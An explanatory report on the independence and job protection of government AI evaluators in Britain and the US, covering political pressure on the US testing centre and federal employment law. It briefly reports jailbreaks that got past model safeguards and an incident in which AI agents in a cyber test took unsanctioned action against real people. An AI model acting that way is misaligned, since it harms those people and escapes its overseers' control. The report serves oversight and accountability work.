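# Can government AI evaluators report what they find? Employment protection and independence in public AI testing bodies

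## What do government AI evaluators do, and what would candid reporting look like?

Several governments run evaluation bodies, whose staff test advanced AI models, often before release, for capabilities that could help someone cause serious harm and for weaknesses in the models' safeguards. AI companies run such tests too, but *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that set up the British body, pointed out that most of this testing happened inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers wanted a tester free of commercial pressure.

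But governments have their own interests. A minister may have spent a year courting the company for investment, and a White House may have promised not to slow the industry down. Whether an evaluator can report unwelcome results depends on employment law, the body's place in government, and the terms on which companies provide their models.

### The main bodies and where they sit

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. According to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work under a cabinet minister.

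The US centre has had three names. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a presentation by the agency's acting director, confirmed that it would stay within NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) described the centre as temporary and urged Congress to write it into statute.

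The US centre is also small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the same reporter that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has a mandate to evaluate frontier models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted in a 2024 critique of the British approach.

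### What they test

The British body began with four areas. Its testers examine whether a model helps people commit cyber crime or acquire weapons, whether it causes wider social harm through manipulation or bias, whether its safeguards survive a determined attack, and whether it has abilities that could put it beyond human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The American centre's remit covers less about society and more about foreign rivals. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also checks adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models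 still unreleased.

Much of this work consists of measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. UK AISI likens its uplift studies to randomised controlled trials. The participants are novices or computer science undergraduates, who stand in for people who might misuse the model.

In a hypothetical study, 60 novices attempt a task that stands in for one stage of making a biological weapon, half of them with access to the model. Eighteen of the 30 with the model succeed, against six of the 30 without it. The uplift is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 17 to 63 points. A report could fairly summarize this result as "the model gives substantial help" or "the size of the effect remains uncertain", but a minister who reads only that summary will get a very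 different impression from each.

Evaluators also have no settled method to appeal to. NIST released draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment in late November 2026. Until evaluators agree on a standard, a superior who wants gentler wording can usually find a respectable technical reason for it.

A result of this kind has no legal force of its own in Britain, where the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The US centre works with developers through voluntary agreements. A finding therefore has an effect only if the people who read it act on it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts among those who receive findings. The US centre coordinates with the defence,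 energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

### The path of one result

The British founding paper and NIST's description of the US centre do not specify who signs off on a finding, so the early steps described here follow the usual chain of command in a government scientific unit.

The tester has more power over the 40-point result than anyone who handles it later. The tester decided what counted as success and which participants to exclude, and writes the first sentence of the summary. A tester who expects trouble and chooses milder wording weakens the finding before anyone else sees it, and no record of a disagreement exists.

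The team lead comes next and can ask for a repeat run, a different statistic or a new opening paragraph, or decide that the work is not ready. Most of this is quality control, and a good lead does a lot of it. To roughly distinguish quality control from softening the findings, one can ask whether the lead would have made the same request if the model had given no help.

The head of the body decides which findings leave the unit and how strongly they are worded. Heads have to consider the next model as well as the current one, and the department that funds the work. In November 2026 the US centre had no permanent head, and ABC News reported that the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director, so one person held two of the posts through which a finding would normally pass.

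Officials in the department turn the technical report into a ministerial briefing, which can reduce three pages to two lines. They can also delay the report or attach a counter-argument, and the minister can decide not to publish it. The British factsheet suggests that the report belongs to the government by that stage, since it explains why "the government" is publishing the institute's findings. In the United States, people above the department can also intervene. According to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments.

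The company may see the result before or after the minister does. It can legitimately object that the testers made mistakes or that the report gives away trade secrets. It can also argue that the test was unrealistic, because developers frequently give the US centre a version with reduced or no safeguards, which customers will never get. This is a serious objection to a headline about "the model", but it is weaker if users can get past the safeguards anyway. In 2024, the US centre's researchers did so with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using publicly available methods, as Brookings recounts. An honest report would give the results both with and without safeguards. A company that dislikes the report can press for cuts, citing confidentiality, and because access is usually voluntary, it can also be slower to provide its next model.

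techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, reported that the institute would publish selected portions of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Somebody has to decide what falls into each category. The developer has an obvious reason to define "proprietary" broadly, and the department has the same reason to define "national security" broadly. Joint work makes it harder to suppress a finding quietly, because two governments hold it. UK AISI and CAISI worked together in July 2026 on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which dealt with a Chinese model.

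### Internal and public candour

Internal candour means telling superiors and ministers the full result, including what they do not want to hear. Public candour means publishing the full result or being free to describe it outside government.

A body can report candidly within government while reporting almost nothing candidly to the public. During the June 2026 halt, the US centre went on evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, according to Hindustan Times, so officials could in principle have been reading blunt reports every week. The reverse is rarer, but it happens when advisers leave a finding out of a minister's briefing and the minister learns of it from a newspaper.

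UK AISI withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, and a government should not publish the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a weapon. A report can omit such material and still be candid if it gives the evaluators' conclusion without altering it, states how strong the evidence is, and discloses that something has been left out.

An evaluator's candour is tested only when its results are unwelcome. According to UK AISI's summary, the Kimi K3 evaluation found that the Chinese model was behind the leading American ones, which no official in Washington had reason to suppress. The finding may be sound, but it gives little evidence of how the centre would handle bad news about an American company. UK AISI's list of publications also includes a better example, the institute's disclosure that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned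 action against real people and organisations. That report embarrassed the institute but did not obviously antagonise a minister or a developer, which would be harder still.

### Three kinds of independence

When British ministers promised independent evaluation in 2023, they meant independence from commercial pressure. Two other kinds of independence matter as much to an evaluator who has an inconvenient finding to report.

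An individual evaluator has job security when managers cannot dismiss, demote or sideline them for reporting an unwelcome result. Employment protection, the legal rules on when and how an employer may take such actions, affects this kind of security directly and the other kinds only indirectly.

Independence from ministers is a property of the testing body, meaning its power to choose what to test, settle the wording of its reports and publish without political permission. Units inside a department have little of this independence by right, even if a friendly minister gives them a lot of freedom.

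A testing body's independence from AI companies depends on how much it needs from them. UK AISI needs access to their models, and it has also described a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, along with closer collaboration with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers presented these close working relationships as an achievement. A tester on good terms with a developer can get a flaw fixed before release, but it also has more to lose by publishing harsh findings.

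An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. A microbiologist in a permanent post may be strongly protected against dismissal for reporting the 40-point result, but if her minister must approve every publication, the minister can keep it from the public. If she instead worked on a six-month contract at an agency with its own legal power to publish, the agency could release her finding, but a manager who disliked it could let her contract run out. In either job, the developer might still decide whether she gets the next model to test.

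### Who the evaluators are

Two people at neighbouring desks can run the same test with very different amounts to lose.

A permanent civil servant has a government post with no end date and, after probation, can usually lose it only on set grounds and through a set procedure. A probationer is in the first months or years of such a post and has few rights against dismissal. A fixed-term employee works for the government until a stated date, after which managers can decline to renew the contract without having to dismiss anyone. A contractor is a person or firm that sells services to the body and is not its employee. A secondee is on loan from another employer and expects to go back. In 2023 the British government was planning secondments with AI companies, some of which had offered staff. A former company employee has left an AI developer for the evaluation body, but may still own shares in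 the developer, have friends there or hope to work there again.

These categories overlap. Someone who left an AI company in the spring may well be on probation in a new job by autumn, with little job security and a strong interest in staying on good terms with their former employer.

### A test case

Suppose the novices' study is real and the model is two weeks from release. The tester writes in a draft report that the model gives substantial help with a dangerous biological task. The department wants the release to go ahead because the company is about to announce a large investment with the minister on stage. A superior asks the tester for three changes that would leave every sentence in the report true: replace "substantial" with "some", open with the width of the confidence interval, and move the result from testing the model without safeguards to an annex.

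The tester can object internally, by writing to the team lead or going to someone more senior. This carries the least legal risk and keeps sensitive details inside government, but the decision stays with people who may already want the softer version. The tester can instead go to an outside body that the law authorises to receive such disclosures. Whistleblower protection, meaning law that forbids punishing a person for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger through certain channels, is most likely to help here. It may not apply, though, because building a capable model is not illegal and a dispute over an adjective can look like an ordinary scientific disagreement. The tester may therefore have to show that the editing hides a danger. An investigation may also take longer than the two weeks. Going to the press is the quickest way to reach the public before the release, but it puts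 the tester at the most risk, since the finding may include classified material or a company's confidential information.

The tester can also make the edits and say nothing. That does the tester no harm at work, and the case does not appear in any count of complaints.

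## What happened at the US evaluation centre in 2025 and 2026?

The fullest public record of political pressure on an evaluation body concerns the US centre, although much of it comes from anonymous officials. It begins with a threat to dismiss staff in February 2025. By late 2026, White House officials had restricted what the centre published and were bringing its senior staff into their own offices. There are no reports that they dismissed any testers to do this.

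### The threat to probationary staff

The centre was fifteen months old, and still called the AI Safety Institute, when its staff learned that they might lose their jobs. On 19 February 2025, Axios reported in *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* that, according to unnamed sources, NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and all its probationary employees expected to be fired. The planned cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff in two parts of the government's semiconductor programme.

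NIST had about 3,400 employees, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), so the plan covered roughly 15% of the agency. The AI institute stood to lose a much larger share because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year at a US agency. It also had no director to defend them, since Elizabeth Kelly had announced her departure two weeks before.

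Nothing in either report suggests that anyone was targeted for dismissal because of what they had found. The administration and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team were trying to dismiss probationary employees across the government. That threat could still make testers cautious, since someone with five months of probation left has a good reason not to annoy anybody.

Neither report establishes how many AI staff lost their jobs. Both appeared before the dismissals, and neither gives a figure for the institute alone. NIST and the Commerce Department had not answered Meyer's questions when his article came out. The figure of 497 counts planned dismissals across all of NIST, so it isn't the number of AI testers fired that February and March. There is still no reliable public count of those firings.

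Axios's description of the institute as "gutted" turned out to be too strong, or at least premature. Seven months later the same unit published a substantial evaluation of Chinese models. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people in Washington widely credited the unit with some of the city's strongest technical talent, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher.

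### The new name, and how much the centre published

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the centre's name and stated purpose in June 2025. In his official statement, which Mitchell (2026) quotes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Those two aims can conflict, because a frank report on a dangerous American model does little to help its developer. A year later, national security became the main argument for restricting the centre's reports.

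By May 2026 NIST had counted more than 40 completed evaluations, but most never became public, so there was less to restrict than the count suggests. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a post on a small website, mistakenly described all of them as a public track record.

NIST's list of the centre's news, which runs to the start of May 2026, includes only a few reports on particular models. Two describe joint tests by the centre and the British institute in late 2024, on American models that were not yet on sale. Another, from September 2025, covers several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one from May 2026 covers their successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which it tested in November 2025. These five published evaluations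 are about one in eight of those completed. The fraction is rough because NIST may have counted several tests of one model separately.

All three reports that followed the renaming dealt with Chinese models. The September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards (NIST, 2025). The American reference models complied with 8%. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. By May 2026, a month before the centre was told to stop publishing, it had already gone about a year and a half without a separate public evaluation of an American model.

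### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the centre. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns was out within days, and Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

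Mitchell gave the department's side in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. The Washington Post reported a different version, which MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, later summarised. The Wall Street Journal text in Hindustan Times and Transformer's analysis gave two more versions.

| Account | Was Burns in the post? | Who ended it? | Reason given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
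| Mitchell | Not fully, he was still going through onboarding | The Commerce Department | It decided to go in a different direction and selected Fall | Unnamed sources and an unnamed department official |
| Washington Post, through MeriTalk | Yes | The White House, by implication | The White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic | A newspaper report at second hand |
| Hindustan Times | Yes, for some days | The White House, which asked him to resign | Some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic | Unnamed people |
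| Transformer | Yes, for four days | The White House | In part, hostility to Anthropic | No source named |

These accounts differ less than they seem to on the first point, since a person can start running an office before the paperwork is finished. Mitchell's article carries a note that an earlier version described Burns as leaving the centre. The change may have been a simple correction, or the department may have cared about the wording. The main disagreement is over who made the decision and why. Three of the four accounts attribute it to the White House, but journalists in Washington often talk to the same few people, so the three reports may not be independent.

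The means of control was the removal of the centre's head. No account links the removal to a test result, and four days would hardly have been enough time to produce one. If the Washington Post is right, the objection was to his former employer, which matters for the other evaluators who have come from AI companies.

### An announcement disappears and the reports stop

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that the centre had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The announcement was gone from the website by the end of May, but The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026), a short explainer from 6 May, records its title and date.

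Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people, reported that White House officials had told the centre to take down the press release while they completed an executive order on AI. Transformer attributed the removal to the Commerce Department, which offered no explanation. The removal is better supported than the White House's role in it, because both outlets reported the removal but only one traced it to the White House. NIST had also given its figure of more than 40 completed evaluations in that press release. None of these sources says that the agreements lapsed.

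President Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It told the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. A week later, the newspaper reported, again citing people familiar with the matter, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans.

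There is a reasonable case for the halt. Publishing details of how well a model breaks into networks could help people who want to use it for hacking, and a government that has just decided to classify such tests may want to settle the rules before releasing more. But the same people also told the newspaper that the halt happened because Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and both explanations could be true. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

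The companies do not appear to have asked for silence. OpenAI had been telling officials that the centre mattered and should keep its powers, and it called for more resources for the centre in a policy paper. It may have acted out of self-interest as well as public spirit, since the centre's staff had worked with OpenAI for years, while the security agencies were less familiar evaluators that might delay a release.

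Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, made the first public objection from Congress. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He signed it alone, and his office released it four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd cited the Wall Street Journal for the halt, so his letter is not independent evidence that it took place. He also made his case in terms that the administration would like, agreeing with its security aims and praising the centre for exposing the weaknesses of Chinese models. He did not ask for reports about American ones.

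### What came out during the halt

After the halt began, NIST still released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. The instruction may have lapsed by then, or it may have had an exception for Chinese models or for work with allies, but no official has said which.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models and answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models. The report was not propaganda, since a centre ordered to make Chinese models look bad would presumably have left out the first two findings.

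But the report has no section on censorship or Communist Party narratives, which had been one of the headline findings about DeepSeek in 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to research that subject and publish the results "as appropriate". The testers may have dropped the tests, or run them and kept the results inside government. The report's statement of scope lists capabilities, security and safeguards, and gives no reason for leaving the subject out.

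These reports also contain information about American models, although not under their own headings. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2. In the Kimi K3 assessment, NIST reported that the most capable models had achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running their own code on the target, in an average of 20 cases out of 41, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to get these numbers. The tables show that leading American models are very good at cyberattacks, but the stated finding is only that the Chinese model trails them.

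### Chris Fall's exit and the questions from Congress

The centre's work seems to have had little influence on one decision during Fall's three months in charge. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last of the controls on 30 June. According to Transformer, Fall had received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before the order. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The testers may have been completely candid in their reports and still had no influence.

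On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was leaving. It gave no reason, and Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, noted that it had provided no further details about the circumstances. Axios, in *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, quoted an unnamed Commerce official who said that the appointment had always been temporary. That would explain a short stay, but not why he left that week with no permanent successor ready. The department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, did not describe the appointment as temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier, became acting head of the centre as well. The department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but in November there was still none.

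Two letters from Democrats followed in August. Five senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, mostly about the Anthropic episode, which they considered opaque and unpredictable. They asked which agencies were responsible for evaluating models, what role the centre had among them, and whether independent experts could take part (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They did not ask about the publication halt.

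Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, questioned Lutnick about the changes. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the company agreements and the block on assessment reports. He also asked whether the centre would go on testing Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September for answers.

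Parts of Khanna's letter are weaker evidence than they appear. Khanna writes in the opening paragraphs that Fall resigned, but in the first question that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the coverage by Axios and Johnson supports the claim that he was ousted. For the halt, Khanna relied on Transformer and the Wall Street Journal, as Budd had, so the two members of Congress, who are from opposing parties, added no new witness.

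### Closer to the White House

By 30 September NIST had renamed its artificial intelligence page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, and the administration soon gave the centre its third name. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department.

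The administration exerted its influence by changing the centre's reporting line, according to unnamed sources. One of them, a White House official, said the administration made the change because problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were being made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with his department. If so, the joint arrangement began in about April, the month Burns was removed, and White House officials already shared in running the centre when they told it to stop publishing.

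Two former officials described an informal reporting line to a White House office in the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* of 8 November. Congress would find this harder to examine than a formal line, because there may be no order or organisation chart to ask for. The White House did not respond to the reporter's specific questions about the centre. The report says congressional questions began in August, but it overlooks Budd's letter in June. It also says the centre had stopped publishing its research, overlooking the two assessments of July.

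Some people whom the Associated Press interviewed, or whose views it described, thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this view some support, because the people who decided what happened to Anthropic's models were in or near the White House, and the testers were not among them. Those decision-makers might at least listen to a centre whose leaders worked nearby.

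Transformer put the US centre's funding for the year at about $15 million. The Associated Press reported $10 million; Transformer's figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Even by the higher figure, the centre's British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Neither outlet reported any new money from the White House.

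Critics expected the opposite effect. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that required executive discretion and secrecy. Both predictions could be right, because officials could hear more from the testers in private while the public heard less. Cairncross, one of the two men due to oversee the centre's senior staff, was also the official named in the reports of the halt.

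Cairncross left the administration later in November, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was named as his successor, according to *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*, a digest of agency reports by Al-Ahed News, a partisan Lebanese outlet. The digest mentions no connection with the centre. Khanna wrote in August as a member of the minority, so he could ask Lutnick for an answer but not compel one. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA*, and committee chairs can demand documents.

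### Whether anyone changed a finding

These reports, letters and official statements contain no claim that anyone altered a finding. The closest is the Associated Press's report that critics worry the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" in future to suit the technology industry. There is already some evidence of muting, if that means keeping results from the public, because officials reportedly ordered this in June.

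The lack of any reported alteration is only modest evidence that none took place, because an outsider would need to compare the published text with the testers' draft, and the centre does not publish its drafts. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but quotes the company's stock market value as of 17 July, the day of release, so someone edited it between those dates. Updating that figure is harmless, but a reader cannot tell whether anything else changed in those nine days.

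There is even less evidence of pressure on individual testers. The actions in 2026 affected directors, senior officials and publications. Christiano was still in his post in July, after Burns had left and shortly before Fall did, and testing continued throughout. The Associated Press mentions departures from the centre without saying who left or why, so some people may have left because they disliked what was happening. Its two sources asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, but the article reports no case of a tester being punished for a result.

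## What protects a US federal evaluator who reports an unwelcome finding?

If a superior at the US centre punished a tester for a result, the tester's remedies would depend mostly on their type of post. A scientist in a permanent post who has finished probation can contest a dismissal before a body outside the department. A recent hire has much less protection, and since June 2026 some senior policy staff, including a few at NIST, have had almost none. President Trump has also fired senior officials at both federal agencies that enforce these rights.

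### How an agency dismisses a tenured employee

Title 5 of the US Code, which contains most of the law on federal employment, gives an agency two ways to remove a tenured employee. Chapter 75 covers removals, suspensions and similar penalties, often for misconduct. Chapter 43 allows an agency to demote or remove people whose work it considers unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress, outlines employees' rights under each.

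The agency must first tell the employee what it intends to do, and the employee can respond before it decides. An employee who loses can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a quasi-judicial agency separate from the departments. One of the board's administrative judges rules first. The board's members can reverse that ruling, and a federal appeals court can review the board's decision.

A sensible manager who wanted to dismiss a scientist over the 40-point result would more likely cite a missed deadline, an ignored instruction to revise the draft or difficulty working with her, and some of that might be true. An appeal lets somebody outside the department examine the explanation, and a manager who expects to have to defend it there may decide not to dismiss her. But the appeal only concerns her job, so winning it would get her post back without changing whatever wording her superiors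 gave the report.

### Probationers, term appointees and the excepted service

Federal employees generally gain appeal rights only after a minimum period of service. Agencies can therefore dismiss probationary employees without the full procedure, which made them the easiest people to cut in February 2025.

Probationers have some protection against retaliation. Section 2302 of title 5 forbids "prohibited personnel practices", which include punishing whistleblowers. Its coverage depends on the type of post and includes the competitive service, the part of government that normally hires by open competition. A probationer there can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such practices. This right is narrower than an appeal, because the probationer has to make a case that the dismissal was forbidden retaliation, whereas a tenured colleague can contest the agency's reasons.

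A term appointee (a fixed-term employee) may also gain appeal rights, but those rights are of little use if managers let the appointment expire.

The excepted service covers jobs for which the government considers the usual competitive examination impractical or unsuitable. Some excepted employees gain the same appeal rights as competitive-service employees after long enough in the job, but the law denies those rights to anyone in a post of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character".

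NIST hires into both services. NIST explained on a web page archived in 2012 that it generally made excepted appointments for people such as experts and consultants, students, faculty members and non-citizens. NIST's advertisement *Division Safety Representative Job in Gaithersburg, MD* (2026) offered a permanent post through direct hire, a procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Neither document concerns the US centre, but an AI specialist could plausibly join it by any of these routes, so two testers doing the same work may have different rights. Most of the centre's staff were on probation in February 2025, and those who stayed have probably finished it. Anyone who joined during 2026 would usually still be on probation at the end of the year.

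### Schedule Policy/Career

In October 2020 President Trump created a category of federal job called Schedule F, for career staff who influence policy. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it on 20 January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published the detailed rule in February 2026. On 3 June Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which moved the first posts into the schedule.

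Staff in these posts remain career employees, whom agencies are supposed to hire on merit, not party affiliation, but they lose their rights under chapters 43 and 75, so an agency can dismiss them at will. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), also abolished the trial period for new appointees to the schedule, though a trial period would have had little purpose when the agency can dismiss them at any time.

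OPM had estimated that the schedule would cover about 50,000 people. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that the June order covered about 8,000, in more than 4,800 listed positions. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that 97% of the positions were at or above the highest grade of the main federal pay scale. The order affected some agencies far more than others. It lists 137 positions at the White House budget office, which has 518 employees, and 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000.

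Bednar, a law professor, doubts that the smaller number reflects restraint. He thinks the administration began with senior posts that fit the statute's wording fairly well, hoping to win in court and then add people with weaker connections to policy. That is a guess about motive, but the administration has already read the statute broadly. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in earlier instructions to agencies, the administration counted "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished proposals for regulations or guidance as policy work. A scientist who helped draft NIST's guidance on measuring uplift would fit that description without having made policy in any ordinary sense.

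### Which NIST posts are on the list

The order's appendix is a 229-page list of job titles and position numbers. Its entry for NIST has four position numbers, all for policy advisers ("Senior Policy Advisor", "Supervisory Policy Advisor" and "Supervisory Senior Policy Advisor") and none for scientists, engineers or model evaluators. The appendix does not show whether any of the advisers work for the US centre, or how many people hold these posts, since several employees can share a position number.

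The centre's testers therefore kept their existing rights in June, unless they held one of those policy jobs. Gilbert Employment Law's *How to Determine If You Are Now In Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), a law firm's guide for federal staff, explains that the president must designate a post before its holder loses any rights, and that later additions will need a separate presidential action. The loss of rights is tied to the job, so moving a listed job to another part of an agency does not take it off the list. A tester who became a policy adviser, or joined the planned move to the White House, would have to check whether the new post was listed.

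A scientific job title does not guarantee exemption. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Bednar found epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians among the listed posts, and could not tell from the appendix what policy work, if any, they did.

The people who receive an evaluator's findings have less job protection than the evaluator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, has more than two dozen position numbers on the list, many of them for export policy analysts and their supervisors. A tester with full appeal rights may therefore give a blunt report to an adviser who has no appeal rights.

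### The argument over at-will policy staff

OPM's case for the schedule begins with how hard it is to dismiss anyone. According to the order, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. These figures measure beliefs, and removing someone may be easier in practice than supervisors think. Still, an evaluation body could have this problem too. A tester who runs careless experiments, or reports catastrophic risks in every model, can ruin the body's reputation, and its head needs some way to replace that person.

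Kupor also argued on democratic grounds that an administration needs senior policy staff who are willing and able to carry out its priorities, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. He said that their politics would not matter and that there would be no loyalty tests. His democratic argument is much stronger for an official who drafts export rules than for a scientist who counts how many novices completed a task, because an election can change what the rules should be but not the count. It applies partly to an adviser who briefs the Commerce Secretary on that count, because the adviser both reports the result and does policy work.

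Kupor also told reporters that the schedule did not interfere with whistleblower protections. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, predicted that people who had once felt safe reporting waste and abuse would fear for their jobs. Neither man offered evidence of how staff would behave under the schedule, and Kupor spoke before Trump signed the order. Much of their disagreement is about who would enforce the ban on retaliation.

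Section 2302 excludes policy-making posts, so staff in the schedule cannot take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel. Their agency must set up its own procedure instead. The National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a hostile opinion article, describes the template OPM offered in February. Under it, the agency's general counsel or an equivalent official decides the complaint, and the employee has no right to take that decision to the appeal board or a court. Reclassified staff who sign OPM's sample form affirm that they accept the change "knowingly and voluntarily", but the form also states that they will lose the position if they do not agree.

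Two days after Trump signed the order, Gilbert Employment Law described the new arrangement as a grievance process inside the agency where the retaliation took place. In a memo of 8 June, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Kupor (2026) listed a revised version of the template and a sample termination notice, but announced no change in who decides a complaint. Kupor is right that retaliation remains forbidden, but an adviser at NIST who suffered it would have to complain inside the same agency or department.

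### The lawsuits

Unions and campaign groups have challenged the schedule in federal courts in Washington and Maryland. The National Treasury Employees Union sued in Washington on the day Trump restored the schedule, but the court paused the case until OPM finished its rule. In March 2026 the court agreed to let the union amend its complaint once the president had listed specific posts. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and several unions brought the Maryland case. When Trump signed the June order, no court had decided whether the schedule was lawful.

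One of the challengers' arguments in these cases is that the law lets a president exempt posts from the competitive service only when this is "necessary". They can cite *NTEU v. Horner*, in which a federal appeals court overturned an earlier reclassification because OPM had not supported its claim that new examinations would cost too much. OPM replies that it has explained its reasons at length this time. The government can also argue that the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review an agency's decisions for arbitrariness, does not cover the president, who lists the posts under the February rule.

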